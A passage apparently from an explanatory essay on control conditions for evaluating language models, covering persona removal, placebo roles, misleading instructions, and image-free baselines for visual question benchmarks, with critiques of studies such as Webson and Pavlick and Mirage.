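Zhu and colleagues used Cramér's V to measure how closely the choice depended on the profession. It runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (the profession determines the choice). The formula is V = √(χ² / (n(k − 1))), where χ² measures how far the counts depart from those expected if profession and choice were unrelated, n is the number of answers, and k is the number of categories in the variable with fewer categories, in this case three.

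With the persona descriptions, V was .928. Nearly all the pharmacists (99.5%) chose the drug conflict and all the molecular specialists chose the genetic evidence, while most of the other two groups chose the complete check. Without the descriptions, V fell to .063, which is about what two unrelated variables would give by chance with 800 answers, four groups and three choices.

The fall was bound to happen because, once the researchers had removed the descriptions, nothing in the prompt distinguished a pharmacist from a coordinator. The four "groups" were only labels in the researchers' records. The control confirms that the association came from the descriptions, but it doesn't show which part of them produced it. The descriptions specified a profession, responsibilities and "review dimensions", the aspects of a case that each reviewer should consider. If a pharmacist's description already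 mentions drug compatibility, the model may just be repeating it.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the assigned dimensions and the lack of matching human answers limit what can be concluded about real professionals. They also call the two V figures descriptive estimates. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash produced the same top priority for each profession, but this is little reassurance if all three models were given the same descriptions. A better control would keep the job titles and swap the review dimensions between professions. If the "pharmacists" then prioritized genetic evidence, the job title would have had little effect on the original result.

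Removing personas can weaken one effect and strengthen another. In a second case, simulated users rated three opening messages for a music and wellbeing service. With personas, the message that began by asking how they felt scored 0.252 points higher on trust than a science-based one, on a seven-point scale. Without personas, the gain was only 0.035 points, but the loss of trust from a warm, friendly message grew from 0.093 to 0.640 points. In a third case, about an accounting firm's contract, removing the personas reversed the ranking of two revised versions. The researchers note that they also assembled the prompt differently in that condition, so they can't attribute the reversal to the personas alone. An evaluator can avoid this problem by deleting the role text and changing nothing else in the prompt.

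### Choosing the placebo roles

"You are a marine biologist" is a fairly good placebo for "You are a literary critic", but every profession has associations that may affect the results. For example, a model playing an accountant may be strict with vague sentences, while one playing a priest may find depth in them. A single placebo is therefore a poor baseline, and it is better to use several from different professions.

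*Principled Personas* has a good list of control roles. For TruthfulQA, it includes experts in cryptography, marine biology, urban planning, chess and quantum mechanics. These keep the claim of expertise and change only the field, so they test whether the field matters. The names and colours in the list claim no expertise, so they test whether any personal detail would have the same effect. A thorough evaluation needs both types of control.

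The list also shows that a placebo can easily be relevant to the task. Its supposedly unrelated experts include one in sudoku and one in inductive reasoning, even though some of the tasks are logic-grid puzzles. Someone who didn't write the roles should check them against the task before the evaluation.

The number of placebos determines how often the critic role would beat all of them by chance. If the critic role had the same effect as the placebos, it would beat all twelve one time in thirteen, or all nineteen one time in twenty, so nineteen placebos are enough to meet the usual 5% threshold for significance.

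Each role also needs several wordings, since instructions with the same meaning can produce quite different scores, as Zhan and colleagues showed in their word-count experiment. "You are a literary critic", "Act as a literary critic" and "Answer as a literary critic would" are a reasonable start. The evaluator should choose the wordings in advance and report the average and spread of scores across them, not the best score. Five wordings each for an expert, a placebo and a contrary role, plus one condition without a role, make 16 prompts. Testing these on 50 aphorisms and 50 nonsense sentences produces 1,600 answers, which is affordable for most models. Each additional placebo role adds 100 answers per wording.

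In practice, a "no role" condition tests the model's default role, because many chat products insert their own system prompt, often with a role in it, and developers train most current models to behave as an assistant even without a system prompt. An evaluator should at least make sure that the system prompt is empty.

### When a role brings out a real skill

A role may be a legitimate way to elicit a skill that the model has but doesn't show by default, rather than a source of contamination. The training text contains good criticism and a great deal of careless comment, and the prompt "You are a literary critic" may steer the model towards the good criticism. If so, an evaluation without the role would underestimate what the model can do.

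This objection is fair, and it justifies using the role when an evaluator wants to know the best a model can achieve. The result then applies to the model with that prompt, and a product that leaves out the role may not show the skill. The control conditions are still needed, because a role that elicits a skill can produce the same score on the aphorisms as a role that inflates every rating.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found some support for elicitation. Across all models and tasks, the focused and niche experts produced significant gains, while the gains from broad and fixed experts were not significant. Each step up in specialization added about 0.8 percentage points to accuracy, as one would expect if a more precise role drew out more precise knowledge.

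But a model wrote those roles after reading the questions, so they may also have worked as hints. For example, "You are an expert in elastic collisions" identifies the area of physics being tested. One of the sample roles given to the role-writing model even included an instruction for doing the task. The task required the answering model to trust a passage over what it already knew, and the role described a niche expert who is good at applying information "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge".

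The results for field of expertise give less support to elicitation. Each step, from an unrelated field to a related one and from a related one to the right one, added only 0.2 points. In many tasks, experts in the right and wrong fields performed about equally well.

To separate the effect of a role from the effect of the hint it contains, an evaluator can add a condition that states the topic without assigning a role, such as "This question is about elastic collisions". If accuracy rises as much as it does with the role, the role added nothing beyond the hint. If the role raises accuracy more than the plain statement does, and roles as experts in other fields don't, elicitation becomes the more likely explanation.

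The critic needs a slightly different test, because there is no answer key for how meaningful an aphorism is. The evaluator can have readers rate the same aphorisms and calculate how well the model's ratings correlate with theirs, with and without the role. Adding a point to every rating leaves the correlation unchanged, so the role can't improve it just by making the model more generous. If the critic agrees with the readers more closely than the default model and the placebo roles do, and still gives the nonsense low ratings, the role has probably improved the model's judgment.

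## Replacing the instruction with an irrelevant or misleading one

Even a model given no role may answer sensibly without using its instruction, because the items alone make the task obvious. To test this, an evaluator keeps the items and replaces the instruction with an irrelevant or misleading one.

Most research on this check uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In one item, the first sentence reports that Milan, home of the La Scala opera house, has renamed a square after the soprano Maria Callas. The second is "La Scala opera house is located in Milan, Italy". The right answer is yes, because the second sentence follows from the first. If the second sentence were "Maria Callas lived in Milan", the right answer would be no, because the first doesn't establish that. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

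The evaluator can put four types of instruction between the two sentences:

| Type | Example | What someone who relies on the instruction would do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that…?" | Judge whether the second sentence follows |
| Misleading | "Is the above paragraph a piece of sports news?" | Answer the question about sport |
| Irrelevant | "If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong." | Guess what the task is |
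| None | The two sentences alone | Guess what the task is |

### Models that succeeded with the wrong instruction

*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) tested more than 30 templates, including instructive, irrelevant and misleading ones, on models ranging from ALBERT (235 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion). In most of the experiments, the models received between 4 and 256 solved examples. The irrelevant templates worked practically as well as the instructive ones, regardless of the number of examples. The results for misleading templates varied between models, but GPT-3 did about equally well with every type of instruction and did badly only when given no instruction.

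These results are less surprising because the prompts included solved examples, and a model can learn the task from those with little help from the instruction. In the tests without examples, which are closer to a prompted evaluation, only the T0 models did much better than chance. T0 is a family of instruction-tuned models, which developers trained further on written instructions paired with correct responses.

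T0++, the version trained on the most datasets, scored 78% when the template asked whether the second sentence was grammatically correct. It scored the same with "Are we justified in saying…?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question correctly would have said yes every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ still scored 72% when the instruction was replaced with a complaint about inflections in Middle English.

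These results are for single templates. On average, T0++ did significantly better with instructive templates than with any other type, so it made some use of the instruction. Webson and Pavlick acknowledge this, but find it "alarming" that even a few useless prompts work so well. They conclude that models probably don't use instructions the way people do.

Most models did worse with no instruction, and several did worse with at least one kind of misleading instruction, which suggests that they weren't simply ignoring the prompt. The answer words had a larger effect than the instruction. When the researchers swapped the words, so that "no" meant that the sentence follows and "yes" that it doesn't, ALBERT's median accuracy after 32 examples fell by 22.2 points. An evaluator who replaces an instruction should therefore keep the answer words the same.

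Webson and Pavlick's conclusion also depends on an assumption about people. They found it "difficult to imagine" a person scoring 72% with the complaint about inflections, but they hadn't tested anyone. If people also score about 72%, the model's result is not evidence that it uses instructions differently than people do.

### Giving the same instructions to people

Two years later, the same two researchers and two colleagues tested this assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023). They selected 22 of the templates: five instructive, ten misleading, five irrelevant and two with no instruction. They combined these with sentence pairs, chosen to be as easy and unambiguous as possible, to make 194 items.

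The researchers received 597 responses from crowdworkers in the United States. Each person saw one test item and chose yes or no, with a small bonus for a correct answer. They then answered four more questions, which tested whether they could do both the inference task and the kind of task described in a misleading instruction. The researchers excluded 93 people who finished all five questions in about 33 seconds or less, which left 504.

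Each participant answered only one test item, so they could not work out over several questions what the researchers wanted. In a small pilot, students who answered the grammar question for 32 items in a row without feedback noticed that nearly every sentence was grammatical and began to doubt the question. One wrote that "maybe grammar also encompasses the validity of the statement". Another student, who was instructed to judge paraphrases but received feedback based on the inference task, soon switched to inference.

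For the misleading condition, the researchers picked sentence pairs for which the instructed task and the inference task have opposite answers. In one item, the passage explains that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe. The instruction asks whether the passage and the next sentence have lots of similar words, and the next sentence is "A Female rabbit is called a buck". Someone who follows the instruction answers yes, while someone who does the inference task answers no.

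The table shows how often the answers were correct for the inference task, regardless of what the instruction asked. Each figure is the median over the templates of that type.

| Instruction | T0++ | Flan-T5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 83.3% | 91.7% | 83.3% | 91.7% | 78.1% |
| Misleading | 60.0% | 80.0% | 60.0% | 30.0% | 26.8% |
| Irrelevant | 70.8% | 54.2% | 70.8% | 70.8% | 75.9% |
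| None | 79.2% | 50.0% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

Contrary to the assumption, people did almost as well with irrelevant instructions as with proper ones. With the complaint about inflections, people scored 79%, T0++ and Flan-T5 83%, GPT-4 75% and GPT-3.5 67%. Without a usable instruction, people seem to treat inference as the default task, so a model that does the same is not behaving strangely. Webson and colleagues call this tendency "likely more a feature than a bug".

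The models were more sensitive to the loss of the instruction than people were. Replacing an instructive template with an irrelevant one lowered people's scores by about 2 points, T0++'s and GPT-3.5's by 12.5, GPT-4's by 21 and Flan-T5's by 37.5. With only twelve items per template, the smaller drops could be noise. (The models' medians also seem to cover only four of the five irrelevant templates, because one is 70.8%, or 8.5 out of twelve, which can't be the median of five whole-number scores.) But Flan-T5 fell close to chance, which doesn't fit the researchers' summary that all the models and people showed similar patterns.

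The assumption was right about misleading instructions. Following the instruction and doing the inference task lead to opposite answers on these items, so a low score means the person or model followed the instruction. People did so about 73% of the time and GPT-4 about 70%, but T0++ and GPT-3.5 did so only 40% of the time and Flan-T5 20%. When the instruction asked whether the two texts had the same meaning, people always answered that question, while T0++ and GPT-4 always did the inference task instead.

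### How solid the human result is

People scored only 78.1% with proper instructions on items chosen to be easy, so some of them were probably careless. Among the 186 people who answered all four extra questions correctly and didn't rush, the median was 90.9% with instructive templates, 88.9% with irrelevant ones and 0% with misleading ones. The 0% partly reflects how the group was chosen, because two of the questions test whether a person obeys a misleading instruction. Webson and colleagues rightly did not use these questions to exclude anyone from the main results.

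Including the 93 fast responders changes the figures to 71.8%, 72.7% and 36.6%. The difference between irrelevant and misleading instructions remains large, so it doesn't depend on the exclusions.

The results for individual instructions are much less reliable. If the exclusions were spread evenly, only about 13 people answered under each misleading instruction. People's scores on the inference task ranged from 0% to 77% across the ten misleading instructions, so under at least one, most people did not do what the instruction asked. The models saw five items per misleading instruction, so one answer changes the score by 20 points.

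The irrelevant condition also still included some instruction. Participants knew that each paragraph contained a yes-no question, and the system prompt gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same information. The irrelevant templates ended with the second sentence in quotation marks followed by a question mark, which suggests that the reader should judge whether it is true. The two templates with no instruction lacked this hint and differed only in sentence order. People scored 62% with one order and 84% with the other.

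Some of the crowdworkers may have known the inference task from earlier studies. In a pilot, 29 people who said they had never taken part in language research followed misleading instructions more strictly than an unscreened group, but the researchers considered the comparison inconclusive.

### Items that separate obeying from ignoring

To test whether a model uses its instruction, an evaluator needs items on which following the instruction and ignoring it give different answers. Suppose the original task is to judge whether a second sentence follows from a paragraph, and the misleading instruction asks instead whether the paragraph is sports news. If the paragraph is a match report and the second sentence follows from it, the correct answer to both questions is yes, so a yes doesn't show which question the model answered.

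The items should also separate the tasks in both directions:

| Paragraph | Second sentence | Answer if the model obeys | Answer if it does inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match report | Does not follow | Yes | No |
| News about an opera house | Follows | No | Yes |

A model that always answers yes would appear to follow the instruction on every item like the first and on none like the second. With equal numbers of both, it scores 50% on either task, which reveals the problem.

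The test items in the 2023 study did not have this balance. For at least eight of the ten misleading instructions, following the instruction meant giving the same answer on every item. The answer was always yes for the grammar question, for instance, and always no for the question about whether the meaning was the same. People later answered extra items that called for the opposite answer, but the paper reports model results only for the test items. GPT-4 scored 0% on the inference task under four misleading instructions and 100% under two others, and a tendency to prefer one answer could explain some of this variation.

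The method works only if the items are easy, because a model that attempts one task but gets a hard item wrong can appear to be doing the other task.

When a task has more than two possible answers, the evaluator should calculate separate reference scores for guessing and for ignoring the instruction. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) does this in a test that gave ChatGPT counterintuitive rules, such as one that flips true and false. Random guessing would score 50%, and ignoring the rule would score 0%. ChatGPT scored between 70% and 80% on one measure, which suggests that it made some use of the rule. Readers could easily have missed this if the researchers had reported only the drop from ChatGPT's normal performance.

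The parts of the prompt that stay the same can also reveal the task. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026), which tests small models, changes only the opening instruction. This is a clean comparison, but in its sentiment task the rest of the prompt still asks for "positive or negative", so a model could recognize the task without the opening line. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) compares four ways of framing the inference question under a system prompt that always calls the model a "natural language inference classifier". That does no harm when every framing is about inference, but if one of the instructions were irrelevant, the system prompt would still reveal the task.

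The literary critic needs a different misleading instruction because its answers are ratings. The evaluator could ask it to rate the length of each sentence from 1 (very short) to 7 (very long), using short aphorisms and long nonsense sentences. A model that follows the instruction gives the nonsense higher ratings. A model that still rates meaning gives the aphorisms higher ratings, and one with a general bias toward high numbers rates both about the same.

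### Other tasks and newer models

Inference may be an unusually natural default. Given a passage, a sentence and a choice between yes and no, most people will probably ask whether the sentence is true. Webson and colleagues acknowledge that other tasks may have a less obvious default, and they cite work in which models performed poorly on arithmetic problems when given irrelevant and misleading prompts. If people saw an aphorism and a seven-point scale without an instruction, some might rate the aphorism's beauty and others how far they agree with it. Before criticizing a model for not rating the aphorism's meaning, an evaluator has to test whether people would rate it.

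A human comparison group is also useful when only the wording of the instruction changes. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade text, had ten annotators rate 650 data points under reworded instructions. It cites earlier work in which rewording the guidelines lowered annotator agreement from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, even though the annotators considered the task unchanged, and reports that its own results are consistent with this. A model that changes a few answers after a rewording may therefore be no less stable than a person.

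All four models in the 2023 study are now old, and there appears to be no published repetition of the full design, with both people and opposed answers, using models from 2025 or 2026. In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2023) tested negated instructions on nine tasks and found that larger models did worse than smaller ones, and far worse than people. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a newer benchmark built on a similar idea, has eight types of instruction that contradict the habits models acquire in training, for example by requesting a deliberately wrong answer.

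The best recent evidence comes from *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026), which tested four open models on multiple-choice questions with the instruction "Pick the most incorrect answer." If a model normally gets the questions right, obeying this instruction and ignoring it lead to different answers. On OpenBookQA, a set of fairly easy science questions, Qwen3.5-27B was wrong 4% to 8% of the time under ordinary prompts and 92% of the time when told to be wrong, so it clearly obeyed. On GPQA, a much harder set, it was wrong 71% of the time when told to be, but it was already wrong 59% to 67% of the time under ordinary prompts, so that result reveals little about whether it obeyed.

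Results for smaller models were harder to interpret, even on the easy questions. Llama-3.2-1B was wrong on 47% to 59% of the OpenBookQA questions under ordinary prompts and on 58% when told to be wrong. The instruction was also blunt, so the fact that Qwen followed it doesn't show that a current model would detect a subtler mismatch, such as a question about paraphrase in place of one about inference.

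The main experiment in *Spurious Prompts* searched for irrelevant system prompts that raise accuracy. A model wrote 24 candidates, a filter removed any that mentioned the subject or a way of solving the problem, and the search rewrote the five best over three rounds. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the final prompts came close to the best of seven ordinary prompting methods on the two smallest models and beat it by 8 and 13 points on the other two.

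These results don't necessarily support the earlier doubts about whether models use instructions because, unlike a pair of sentences, a mathematics or multiple-choice question already states its own task. The irrelevant prompts also still included an instruction to answer the user's question. The search kept the best of many candidates, so the results don't show how a typical irrelevant prompt affects performance.

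Some of the gain may come from the format of the answers. Batorski and colleagues took a prompt they had found for one model on medical multiple-choice questions and gave it to Qwen3.5-0.8B with school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 0.13%, compared with 27% to 54% under ordinary prompts. A score that low suggests the model was answering in the wrong form, perhaps with an option letter, rather than being unable to do the mathematics.

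A search also found prompts made mostly of gibberish, with just enough English to specify the output format. On GPQA, these raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy to 55.2%, about the same as the readable irrelevant prompts (54.4%) and well above the best ordinary prompt (41.1%). An evaluator can measure how much of such a gain comes from the format by adding a condition that contains only the format requirement.

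## Withholding the material that the question depends on

An evaluator can also keep the instruction and withhold the material it refers to, such as the passage, the question or the image. The resulting score is a partial-input baseline. Chizhov and colleagues measured one by deleting the start of each HellaSwag passage.

For a prompted model, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a part of the item that a proper answer needs.
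2. Delete it from every item and leave the instruction, the options and the settings as they were.
3. Run the model and score its answers by the same rule.
4. Compare the result with the full-input score and with chance.

If a model still scores well after the material is deleted, it could be using a surface cue, general knowledge or a memory of the test, and the deletion alone doesn't show which.

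### Earlier versions of the test

In 2018, two research groups, led by Suchin Gururangan and Adam Poliak, applied this idea to natural language inference. They trained classifiers on only the second sentence of each pair, which makes the task impossible in principle. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time on the SNLI dataset, which has three possible labels, but Gururangan's classifier scored 67.0%, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) note in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. One reason is that the crowdworkers who wrote the sentences tended to use particular words when writing contradictions.

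Those classifiers learned the cues from the dataset's own training items. A prompted model may be able to use such cues without that training. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) showed language models only the answer options of multiple-choice questions, after a few solved examples. In 11 of 12 cases, the models did significantly better than a baseline that always picks the most common answer. Larger models tended to score higher, so newer models may be able to answer from the options alone on a test where older models could not.

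A related method replaces the whole input with something neutral, such as "N/A", to measure which answer the model prefers before it has read anything. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) uses this preference to correct the model's answers. For each possible answer y, the correction is:

corrected score(y) = p(y | real input) / p(y | "N/A")

where p is the probability the model assigns to y. The answer with the highest corrected score wins. Suppose a model rates a film review as positive with probability 0.7 and negative with 0.3, but rates "N/A" as positive with 0.8 and negative with 0.2. The corrected scores are 0.875 and 1.5, so the answer changes to negative. When GPT-3 sorted news stories by topic without solved examples, the correction raised its accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9%.

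"N/A" is not always neutral, however. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the sentence and the question, the model leans towards yes, possibly because the two texts are identical. Random words aren't reliably neutral either. The literary critic's input is a single sentence, so "N/A" would be a reasonable way to find the default rating, and it leaves even less to interpret than a nonsense sentence.

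### Image questions without the images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four models that accept images as well as text on questions from six benchmarks, with and without the images or videos. The models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Three of the benchmarks were medical or biological: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (clinical cases). The other three, MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME, covered academic subjects and general video.

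The prompts were identical with and without the images. On MicroVQA, for instance, the system prompt told the model to answer "based on the microscopy image" even when there wasn't one. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. On individual benchmarks they kept between 60% and 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top of that range.

In a separate test, Asadi and colleagues asked the models 200 questions about images that were never attached. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. The researchers call such an invented image a mirage. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests that this happens because training data never include questions whose image is absent, so nothing in training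 discourages a model from assuming the most likely image and answering questions about it.

The prompts also named the benchmark ("You are answering questions from the MicroVQA dataset"). Adding the name alone raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on both benchmarks where the researchers tested this. Some of the accuracy that remains without images may therefore come from remembered test items or familiarity with the dataset's patterns. An evaluator should leave the name out because it helps the model in a way unrelated to the task.

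### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, the model outperformed the leading image-capable models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions in its original training.

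The human figures probably come from the benchmark's own study, *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025), in which three radiology residents answered four-option questions on 200 randomly chosen cases. The residents scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%, an average of 70.9%. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, scored 83.8% on the same cases, and Pal and colleagues presented this as a milestone at which AI exceeded expert performance in reading chest X-rays.

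That conclusion assumes the model and the residents were doing the same task. The residents looked at X-rays, but a model could have learned what right answers tend to look like, because GPT-4o wrote the questions and options from the original radiology reports. Pal and colleagues describe seven automatic checks on each question, covering its format, difficulty and clinical soundness, but none tests whether a model can answer without the X-ray.

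The text-only model's result doesn't prove that MedGemma used such cues. The text-only model had 100,000 practice questions and the residents had none, so its lead may come largely from familiarity with how the test was written. But if a model can win without seeing the X-rays, a higher score is no longer evidence of skill at reading them. Pal and colleagues would need MedGemma's score without the images, and ideally the residents' score without them too, to compare how much each gains from seeing the images.

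*MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025) shows the same problem with a prompted model and no extra training. Biologists answered one another's questions, with internet access and up to three minutes per question, and scored 50.3%. OpenAI's o1 scored 52.8% with the images, slightly more than the biologists, and still scored 49.2% without them.

### Telling the model that the image is missing

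The wording of this control can change its result. In a second no-image condition, Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to GPT-5.1's prompt. The instruction began "However, the image has been removed for this question" and told the model to take its best guess and write its reason. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23 of 30 subjects, rose in five and stayed the same in two. If the instruction made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

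Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it assumes that an image exists, and reasons more cautiously from the text when told to guess. This is possible, but besides revealing that the image was missing, the added instruction asked for a guess, asked for a written reason, and contradicted the earlier instruction to use the image. Any of these might have lowered the score. A useful extra condition would keep the image and still ask the model for its best guess and a written reason. If accuracy also fell there, knowing that the image was missing would not fully explain the original drop.

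The difference matters for benchmark design because authors often tell a model that the image has been removed when they look for questions that don't need it. Burgess and colleagues did this when they wrote MicroVQA. Their first attempt at generating multiple-choice questions failed because GPT-4o scored almost as well without the images (82.7%) as with them (85.1%). They improved the format and then used a program called RefineBot, in which one model tries to answer a question without the image and explains how it did so, and another rewrites the question to block that strategy. They told the answering model in its prompt that the image would not be provided. If models do better when they aren't told this, this kind of filter will miss some questions that don't need the image.

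Removing the image without telling the model gives the cleaner contrast, because only the image changes. But some models will notice and decline to answer, and if refusals are scored as wrong, the score can fall below chance. Announcing the removal gets more answers but adds a new instruction. An evaluator should run both versions, report them separately and count the refusals.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

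Asadi and colleagues divide a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and call the result the mirage score. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 answered 456 of 1,042 questions correctly without images (43.8%) and 61.5% with them, which gives a mirage score of 0.71.

Random guessing alone would produce a fairly high ratio. VQA-RAD, as they used it, consists of yes-no questions, so a coin would be right half the time. If a model scored 70% with the images and then answered at random without them, it would still appear to have kept 71% of its accuracy. To avoid this, the evaluator can subtract the chance level from both scores:

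chance-corrected ratio = (accuracy without − chance) / (accuracy with − chance)

Some MicroVQA questions have only four options, and Burgess and colleagues give the random baseline as 22.0%, which makes the corrected ratio 0.55. Asadi and colleagues describe the benchmark as having five options per question, which would make chance 20% and the ratio 0.57.

The table applies the correction to the three models and three benchmarks for which *Mirage* gives exact counts. It uses chance levels of 22% for MicroVQA, 20% for MedXpertQA-MM (five options) and 25% for MMMU-Pro, which Asadi and colleagues describe as a four-option test.

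| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
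| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

All nine scores without images are still well above chance, so the main finding still holds. But it is considerably weaker, particularly for Gemini 3 Pro, which had the best score with images on every benchmark and the worst without them. Gemini 3 Pro may rely more on the images than the other models do, or it may have declined to answer more often when they were missing.

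These counts also contradict a claim in the paper. Asadi and colleagues write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images, and adding them raised its score by 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, the figures are 37.9% and 39.9 points. The claim may be based on a different set of runs.

When a model does only slightly better than chance with the full input, the corrected ratio can vary greatly because its denominator is tiny. The plain contrast, which is 17.7 points for GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, doesn't have this problem and belongs next to the ratio.

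### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues also propose B-Clean, a way to repair existing benchmarks. Each model being compared first answers every question without images. The evaluator removes every question that any model got right, and the models then answer the remaining questions with the images. With GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, this removed 802 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions (77.0%), 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM, and 75.3% of MMMU-Pro.

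Much of this could be luck. With five options, a random guesser misses a question 80% of the time, and three independent guessers all miss it 0.8³ = 51% of the time, so filtering with them would remove 49% of a benchmark that had no cues. At MicroVQA's chance level of 22%, it would remove about 52%.

The three models were not guessing at random, but the MicroVQA questions they answered correctly overlapped only slightly more than they would have by chance. If each model's correct answers had been independent of the others', 79% of the questions would have been removed, close to the actual 77%. If a fixed group of badly written questions had accounted for most of the correct answers, the models would have tended to get the same questions right, and fewer would have been removed. The paper's term for the removed questions, "compromised", is therefore too strong for many of them.

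After cleaning, the models' scores on MicroVQA with images fell to 15.4% for GPT-5.1, 22.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 23.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. Guessing would give about 22%, so both Gemini models are at chance and GPT-5.1 is below it. Being unable to interpret the images doesn't by itself explain GPT-5.1's score.

The most likely explanation is how B-Clean selects questions. It keeps only those that GPT-5.1 answered wrongly without the image. If the text of some questions strongly suggests a particular wrong option, the model may pick that option with or without the image and get those questions wrong again. A model that always repeated the answer it gave without the image would score 0% on the cleaned set, and one that guessed at random would score 22%. GPT-5.1's 15.4% could come from a mixture of the two, with some real use of the images as well. Chance also plays a part with only 240 questions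 left, although a shortfall this large would be fairly unusual for a random guesser.

The collapse is consistent with the images being useful to GPT-5.1. It answered about 641 questions correctly with images and 456 without, so at least 185 questions went from wrong to right when the image was added. These questions are the best evidence that GPT-5.1 was using the images, but only 37 of them are in the cleaned set. B-Clean removed the other 148 or more (at least 80%) because one of the Gemini models had answered them correctly without the image, perhaps by luck.

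On MMMU-Pro, by contrast, all three models still scored between 67% and 73% after cleaning, far above chance, which is good evidence that they use the images on that benchmark. Asadi and colleagues also point out that the models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, but both times only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places. Their scores on the cleaned versions were about one point apart on one benchmark and two on the other. Differences that small, on 428 and 514 questions, could easily be noise.

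The researchers say that cleaned scores are relative and apply only to the models that took part in the cleaning. Two changes would make the method more reliable. An evaluator could run each question without the image four times, shuffling the options each time, and remove it only if a model is right every time. A random guesser would do this on 0.16% of five-option questions. The evaluator could also choose the questions with one group of models and test another, so that no model is tested on questions selected for its own mistakes.

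### When the partial input isn't enough

A test may still contain cues even if a model scores at chance when part of the input is withheld. Feng and colleagues showed this by building datasets with obvious cues that a partial-input baseline can't detect.

In the first, they replaced the opening sentence of each SNLI pair with the name of the right label. Each second sentence appeared three times, once with each label. A classifier that sees only the second sentence can do no better than chance, while one that sees both can score 100% by reading the label. Hiding the second sentence instead would reveal this, because the label would still be visible. They therefore made another version by adding a code word to each sentence, so that only the two code words together identified the label. For instance, A with B meant that the second sentence followed from the first, A with F meant that it contradicted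 the first, and A with D meant that it did neither.

Real datasets may contain subtler versions of this. A classifier built on BERT, an early language model from Google, scored 88.3% on SNLI with both sentences and 70.1% with only the second. When Feng and colleagues gave it the second sentence and the last noun of the first, it scored 74.6%, solving 15% of the questions that had seemed to require the whole pair. For example, given "The young boy is crying" and the noun "camera", the classifier correctly answered that the two sentences contradicted each other, apparently because the training data describes children smiling at cameras.

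Feng and colleagues call the pattern an artifact because they consider the extra word useless to a person. That is debatable, because people also know that children tend to smile in photographs. But the classifier hadn't compared the two sentences, which is the skill the test is supposed to measure.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a model uses a cue because the cue exists. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) distinguishes a cue's existence from its use, and notes that researchers usually test for use with new examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes a similar test for inference that alters the input and checks whether a model that sees all of it responds to the change.

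With images, the simplest version is to keep the question and options but attach a different X-ray, for which another option is correct. A model should change its answer if it reads the X-ray and will repeat it if it relies on the text. Unlike deleting the image, swapping it leaves the item complete and normal-looking, so the model has no reason to refuse and the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether to say that something is missing.

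### When answering without the image is reasonable

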